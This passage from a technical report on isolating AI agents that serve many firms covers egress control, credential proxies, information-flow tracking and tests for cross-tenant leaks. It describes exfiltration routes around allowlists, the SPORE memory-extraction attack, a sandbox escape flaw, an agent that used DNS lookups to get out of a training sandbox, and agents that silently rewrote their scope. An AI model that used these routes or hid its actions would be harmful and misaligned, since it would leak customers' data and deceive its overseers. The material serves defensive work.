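An attacker who controls firm A's agent from outside still has to get the data out of the sandbox. Controlling what leaves the sandbox (egress control) therefore protects firm A's own documents. It is also the last barrier if another fault has given the agent firm B's data.

The usual control is an allowlist of destinations. In the simplest version, a setting in the container directs programs to send their traffic through a proxy, which checks each destination against the list. But programs can ignore the setting, so a captured agent can open a direct connection instead. NanoClaw's stricter option, called egress lockdown, puts the agent's container on an internal network with no route to the internet, where it can reach only the gateway that runs the proxy. If NanoClaw can't set this up, it doesn't start the agent.

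NanoClaw leaves the lockdown off by default because it breaks any tool that needs the internet but can't use a proxy. That default is reasonable for a personal assistant. NanoClaw's developers recommend turning the lockdown on when agents deal with untrusted people or hold credentials worth stealing, and a host with 40 firms meets both conditions.

#### Ways around an allowlist

Even if all traffic has to be checked against a list, there are several known ways around it. The table gives four that Ghosh designed Tracekit Box to block. Tracekit Box's microVM has no network card and can reach the outside only through a program on the host.

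| Weak point | How data gets out, or the agent gets in | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookups (DNS) | The agent hides data in the website names it looks up | The host looks up names, and the microVM can't |
| Internal addresses | A harmless-looking name leads to an internal service, such as the cloud's metadata service | The host refuses internal addresses whatever the list permits |
| Changing addresses | A name points somewhere else after the check | The host connects to the address it checked |
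| Mismatched names | An encrypted connection names an approved site but carries a request for another | The name on the connection must match the one the agent asked for |

Ghosh cites a September 2026 report in which OpenAI described a research agent that had used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox, with no attacker involved.

If an agent requests a site that isn't on the list, Tracekit Box can hold the connection for up to two minutes while a person on the host decides whether to allow it. This makes a short list more practical, but someone has to be available. Tracekit Box is an early version. It passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, and automated tests with malformed input found nine faults, which Ghosh fixed.

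#### Approved servers that pass data on

An allowlist limits which servers an agent can contact, but not what those servers do next. Ghosh gives the example of a service that downloads software packages on request. An agent could put private data in its request, and the service would send that data to another machine while looking for the package.

A flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product for running code in isolation, works on the same principle. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that researchers at the security startup AIR found the flaw and published it in October 2026. An agent could present a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. While checking the certificate, that server contacted the attacker's machine and passed on information. The sandbox never connected to that machine itself, so its filter did not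 detect the leak.

According to AIR, Vercel needed more time to fix the flaw, which was still unfixed when Smalley reported it on 13 October. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited it but couldn't rule it out. AIR works on AI security, so it benefits from attention to such flaws. Vercel hadn't responded to Smalley's request for comment.

Large public services are a more ordinary problem. If the list of approved destinations includes a file-sharing site, the attacker can open an account there and have firm A's agent upload the contracts to it. The upload looks like normal work. A narrow list helps, and so does a proxy that allows only firm A's own account on the site.

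#### Keys the agent can use but not hold

An agent often needs a password or key to use an outside service. If the key is in the container, a captured agent can send it to the attacker, who can then use it from anywhere until someone cancels it. A credential proxy keeps the key outside:

1. The host gives the agent a placeholder in place of the key.
2. The agent sends its request, with the placeholder, to the proxy.
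3. The proxy checks that this agent may use the key and that the request is going to the right service.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
5. If the key appears in the service's answer, the proxy removes it before passing the answer back.

NanoClaw and Tracekit Box work broadly like this, though only Ghosh describes the last step. NanoClaw's gateway can use any key the operator has granted to the agent's group. If the key vault is unavailable, NanoClaw doesn't start the agent, because it would otherwise have to put real keys in the container.

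A single proxy serving all 40 firms holds every firm's keys. It must identify the firm by the connection, as NanoClaw's host does with messages. Running a separate proxy for each firm would avoid the problem with little overhead.

A captured agent can still use a key held behind such a proxy, even though it can't steal it. If firm A's key permits sending email, the attacker can make the agent send some. NanoClaw can require an administrator to approve each use of a key, and shows them the destination and the beginning of the message. Requiring approval suits payments and other rare actions better than everyday email.

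#### Tools as destinations

Tools run by outside companies are also permitted destinations, because the agent has to send them something to use them. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes an attack called SPORE, in which a malicious tool extracts the agent's long-term memory. The agent's memories and its tools' descriptions are in the same context, so a tool can influence what the agent sends it. SPORE also leaves traces in the memory that keep the attack going in later sessions.

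The researchers recovered up to 80% of the stored records when users could trigger the attack any number of times, and 47% when users triggered it only 20 times. Separating the users' memories didn't prevent this, because each user's own agent sent that user's records to the tool. If the 40 firms all use the same malicious tool, its operator can collect data from all of them without any data crossing between their sandboxes.

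### Tracking where information came from

Allowlists and credential proxies check where a message is going. Information-flow tracking also checks what went into it. Dorothy Denning described the basic theory in 1976, long before language models. The system labels each piece of data with the people who may read it. When a program combines several pieces, the result may go only to people who may read all of them. If *A*(*x*) is the set of permitted readers of *x*, the rule for a message *m* made from *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub> is

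*A*(*m*) = *A*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

An email that draws on firm A's contract could then go to firm A's staff but not to an address the attacker supplied. The check doesn't depend on whether the model recognised the attack.

The main difficulty is that a model mixes everything in its context. Once firm A's agent has read a confidential contract, anything it writes afterwards might contain part of that contract, so a cautious system must restrict all its later output. The agent soon can't send anything outside the firm, including replies to customers.

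CaMeL, which researchers from Google and ETH Zurich described in 2025, reduces this problem by splitting the work. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, and another reads untrusted text but can't call tools. A conventional program carries out the plan, keeps a label on every value and checks the labels before each tool call. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with this protection and 84% without it.

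Someone still has to write the rules and label the data correctly. Many useful messages need exceptions to those rules. For example, firm A may want its agent to send part of a contract to the other party's lawyer. Either a person approves each exception, or a model decides and can be wrong. Labels also miss indirect signals. If the agent sends a routine message only when a contract contains a certain clause, the recipient learns that the clause is there without receiving any labelled text.

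A much simpler version may be enough for a boundary between firms. If firm A's agent can reach only firm A's data, everything it sends can carry the same label, and the gateway needs only a list of the people and services that firm A permits. Detailed tracking is more useful within a firm, where one agent may handle personnel files, contracts and emails from strangers.

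## How can an operator check that isolation holds?

An operator can build every boundary described so far and still get one wrong, for example by mistyping a mount path. The most direct way to find such a mistake is to create two test customers on the real service, give one of them records that exist nowhere else, and try to read those records from the other's account.

### A test with two tenants

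The operator sets up the invented customers, tenant A and tenant B, exactly like any of the 40 firms. In every place that may hold tenant B's data, the operator plants a marker, which is a long random string inside an otherwise ordinary record. Each place gets a different string, so if a marker turns up in tenant A, the operator can also tell which path it took. A model may drop the string when it summarises a record, so the record should also contain a distinctive invented fact, such as a merger with a company that doesn't exist.

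The operator then gives an attacker full control of tenant A's agent. If a real model chose the tool calls, its refusals could hide a broken boundary. A script can take the model's place and send any call or command that the agent could send.

| Path | Tenant B's marker | What tenant A's agent tries |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A contract in B's folder | Opening it directly, and leaving links for host programs to follow |
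| Messages and sessions | A chat, a scheduled task and a failed message | Reading other sessions and scheduling a task for B |
| Tools and database | A row in every table with customer data | Naming B, guessing record numbers and joining tables |
| Document search | An indexed contract | Searching for the contract's own text |
| Long-term memory | A past request | Repeating the request almost word for word |
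| Prompt cache | A long random prompt that B has just sent | Sending the same prompt and checking the response time and cached-token count |

The search probe copies the contract's text to give it the best chance of a match. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, warns that an attacker could craft a query to closely match another tenant's documents.

An operator who tests only with attack prompts would miss much of what this table lists. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that no attack prompt extracted another tenant's data, but the experiment did not cover leaked database credentials or shared logs.

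### Where to look for the markers

The operator should judge the test by the server's logs and the data that reached tenant A, never by the agent's own account. In the hotel experiment, agents that rewrote their scope didn't mention it. The operator should search for markers in tool results, the model's context, tenant A's files and memory, and outgoing traffic.

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, found that checking only one of these places can mislead. They tested 265 invented workplace scenarios in which a team shares a system of agents. When they gave the agents a private and a shared memory, the share of inappropriate details that agents passed on in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strictest privacy instruction. But the agents left information in the shared memory instead. Counting both messages and shared memory, the share of restricted facts that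 reached the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the instruction.

A task can also succeed while the agent misuses someone else's account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes three events: another user's login reaches the model, the agent uses it, and the other user's account changes. The study pooled 763 past logins from 99 simulated users in one memory. Searches of that memory returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, yet the agents rarely used one. A stress test replaced the user's own login with another user's and left out the owner's name. Seven models then used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each. Across the study, 29 runs passed the task's official check while the agent was acting in another user's account.

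For the 40 firms, the operator should count a login that reaches the wrong agent as a failure even if the agent ignores it, because an attacker would use it. Dividing the memory by user was the only arrangement So and colleagues tried that eliminated this exposure. The operator should also compare tenant B's data before and after the test to catch unauthorised changes.

### Controls and deliberate faults

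A server that returns nothing to anyone would pass a test that only checks for leaks. Every forbidden read therefore needs a positive control, a permitted read along the same path that must succeed. The retest of the repaired memory service in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* included such a control, and all 36 permitted reads succeeded. The service's search had earlier missed about a seventh of the records the caller was allowed to see, because they ranked too low. In a system like that, a marker may be missing from the results only because the search ranked it too low.

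The test must also be able to fail when isolation is broken. Baig and colleagues found that one of their older checks recorded the same verdict whatever the database returned. An operator can catch this flaw by deliberately breaking isolation in a copy of the service, for instance by mounting tenant B's folder in tenant A's container, and confirming that the test reports a leak.

Other faults show whether the service fails closed:

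| Deliberate fault | Safe result |
|---|---|
| The scope is an empty list | No rows |
| The request has no token | Refusal |
| The token has a bad signature or a malformed customer identifier | Refusal |
| The sandbox software is unavailable | The agent doesn't start |
| The egress gateway or key vault is unavailable | The agent doesn't start |

An empty scope is risky because a program that builds its filter from the list of tenants may leave the filter out when the list is empty. Baig and colleagues' code instead adds a condition that is never true, so the database returns nothing.

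An empty result can look safe even when the test is inconclusive. In one reported test, a scope that contained tenant 1 and two meaningless entries returned no rows. The test user had no rows under tenant 1, so the result couldn't show whether the valid entry still worked. A marker record for tenant 1 would have shown whether it did.

### What do zero leaks prove?

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of leaking, independently of the others. The probability that *n* trials all come back clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

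(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. (The bound of about 10% given earlier for 33 clean trials comes from a slightly more cautious formula.)

| Clean trials | Leak rate still possible | Leaks a day at that rate, with 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
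| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

*Securing the Agent* tested each configuration with 300 cross-tenant queries. A test of that size can't rule out a leak rate of 1%, even if no query leaks data. A service that leaks on 1 in 10,000 such queries would pass the test 97% of the time, yet it would leak ten times a day if it received 100,000 of them daily.

The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, while an attacker looks for an unusual one that works. Repeating a request also adds little when the result doesn't depend on chance. If a database filter always treats the same query the same way, sending it 300 times amounts to one trial, and 300 different queries would be more informative. Repetition is worthwhile for faults that depend on timing, such as a reused connection that still carries the previous tenant's scope. To find those, the operator should run both tenants at once under heavy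 load.

### Checking the structure instead

The operator can check some properties without sampling. For example, they can list the mounts of a running container to confirm that tenant B's folder isn't among them, or request the tool server's list of tools to confirm that no argument selects a customer. Baig and colleagues also analysed their server's source code and found that every tool that reads the database goes through the module that adds the filter.

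Such a check depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. A missing mount protects firm B's files only if the kernel enforces isolation, no socket or network share leads to the same files, and no host program will fetch them for the agent. A missing argument protects firm B's rows only if the agent can't change the scope elsewhere, as agents did in 12 of the 373 hotel trials. The identity provider must also list the right firms. If an administrator grants access to the wrong tenant, the isolation can work correctly and still expose that tenant's data.

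The two methods work best together. The structural check covers every request that uses the path, and the two-tenant test can expose a false assumption, such as a forgotten network share.

### Formal definitions of data isolation

Both methods need a precise statement of what counts as a leak. Baig and colleagues call their goal scope confinement. For a user *p* and any sequence of tool calls *σ* in that user's session, they require

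Rows(*σ*) ⊆ ⋃<sub>*t* ∈ *E*(*p*)</sub> Rows(*t*)

Every row returned must belong to a tenant in *E*(*p*), the set of tenants that the user's credential covers. An operator can check this if the logs record which tenant owns each returned row. The definition doesn't cover files, messages or memory.

Siu and colleagues give a broader definition based on where information comes from and where it goes. Let *L*(*x*) be the sources of the information *x* in a tool call, *D* the call's destinations, and *R* the set of permitted pairs of source and destination. The call respects data isolation if

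(*s*, *d*) ∈ *R* for every *s* ∈ *L*(*x*) and every *d* ∈ *D*

Suppose firm A's agent sends an employee a note based on firm A's lease and firm B's contract. The employee is allowed to receive information from the lease but not from the contract, so the whole note is a violation.

Siu and colleagues treat *L* as an ideal function because nobody can reliably trace which parts of a model's context shaped a given sentence. Markers are a partial substitute. If a random string exists only in tenant B's contract and appears in tenant A's output, it certainly came from that contract. But a paraphrase can leak information without containing a marker, so finding no markers doesn't prove that *L* excluded tenant B.

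### Leaks that appear in a later session

In *Position*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks that reset the agent between tasks, because a reset erases the stored information that a later session could leak. In their example, a legal research agent helps a lawyer on Monday with a brief involving a sealed witness's identity, then reveals the name on Friday to a lawyer on another case. Someone who examined only Friday's session would see only a helpful answer.

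In a two-tenant test, the operator should therefore run tenant B's sessions first and keep everything the service normally keeps. After any overnight jobs have finished, such as those that summarise memories, the operator opens a new session in tenant A and searches for the markers.

Some benchmarks now test an agent on one continuing history that involves several users. *GateMem* (2026) simulates hospitals, offices, schools and households in 91 episodes, each with about 13 people who share the agent's memory. The episodes include 2,218 questions, each of which tests whether the agent answers a legitimate request, withholds restricted information or honours a deletion. With the full history in its context, GPT-5.4 failed 10.4% of the access checks in the hospital episodes and 33.9% in the office ones.

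*GateMem* also tested a system that retrieved selected records along with the access rules. It failed 19.9% of the office checks, fewer than before, and 10.9% of the hospital checks, about the same as before. But it correctly answered only 37.1% of legitimate hospital questions, compared with 91.4% for the full history, a loss that would not show up in a benchmark that counted only leaks.

*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) reports far fewer leaks of private facts. Its benchmark, CrossLearnBench, plants private facts in users' working files and lets agents learn from each other's work over several rounds. The researchers' own memory system separates private from shareable material before two isolated programs write it to memory. Agents opened the planted files in 11% to 26% of attempts, so they had access to facts they could leak, but at most 0.02% of probes found a private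 fact in memory that other users could read. Users' preferences, such as document formatting, leaked in 0.9% to 4.8% of probes.

Three of the four versions of this system leaked no private facts in about 18,000 probes each. By the 3/*n* rule, the leak rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,000. The true upper bound is probably higher, because many probes searched the same stored memories and so weren't independent. Wang and colleagues say that such low rates don't justify deploying a shared memory without access control.

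Gupta and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In tests without memory, between 10% and 34% of restricted facts reached the wrong user when each user had a separate agent. They acknowledge that they couldn't measure leaks from one task to the next because they tested each task separately.

*GateMem* and *PiSAs* mostly measure whether a model withholds information that the system lets it access. Their results are a reason to prevent that access when tenants are unrelated firms. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, found no benchmark that tests an agent across a database, document search, tools, memory and messages under one privacy policy, so operators still have to test their own combination of these components.

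### Checks that continue after launch

A clean test result applies only to the day of the test, because a running system can gradually diverge from the configuration its operator approved. This is called configuration drift. For example, an engineer may add a mount to solve a support problem and forget to remove it. A program can detect drift by comparing each running container's mounts, privileges and network connections with an approved template. It should examine the container itself, because the configuration file may not include manual changes.

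New tools should stay switched off until they pass the two-tenant test. Database changes need a check too. Baig and colleagues compare their server's list of tables with the live database whenever they run their tests. When they introduced this check, it found three wrong entries, one of which had made the server return records that customers had deleted. A similar check could look for new tables that contain customer data but have no row-level security policy.

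The operator should also compare the installed sandbox version with the latest release and its security fixes, since some products have fallen more than a year behind. After an update, the operator should repeat the test.

Audit records must identify the true caller. In the hotel experiment, the log did not do so when agents borrowed another trial's session file, so a safer log also records the container or connection each call came from. By recording the scope in force at each call, Baig and colleagues found all 12 agents that had rewritten their scope.

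The production log lists the tables that a query touched but not the filter it used. If an accountant's agent is allowed to read three firms' data and reads the wrong firm's, the log entry looks normal. Recording which tenants' rows the server returned would make the mistake visible.

The operator can keep tenant B on the live service permanently and raise an alarm whenever one of its markers appears in another tenant's tool results, memory or outgoing traffic. This would detect a missing filter that exposes every tenant's rows, but not a leak that involves only two other tenants. The operator can check that the alarm still works by occasionally copying a marker into tenant A.
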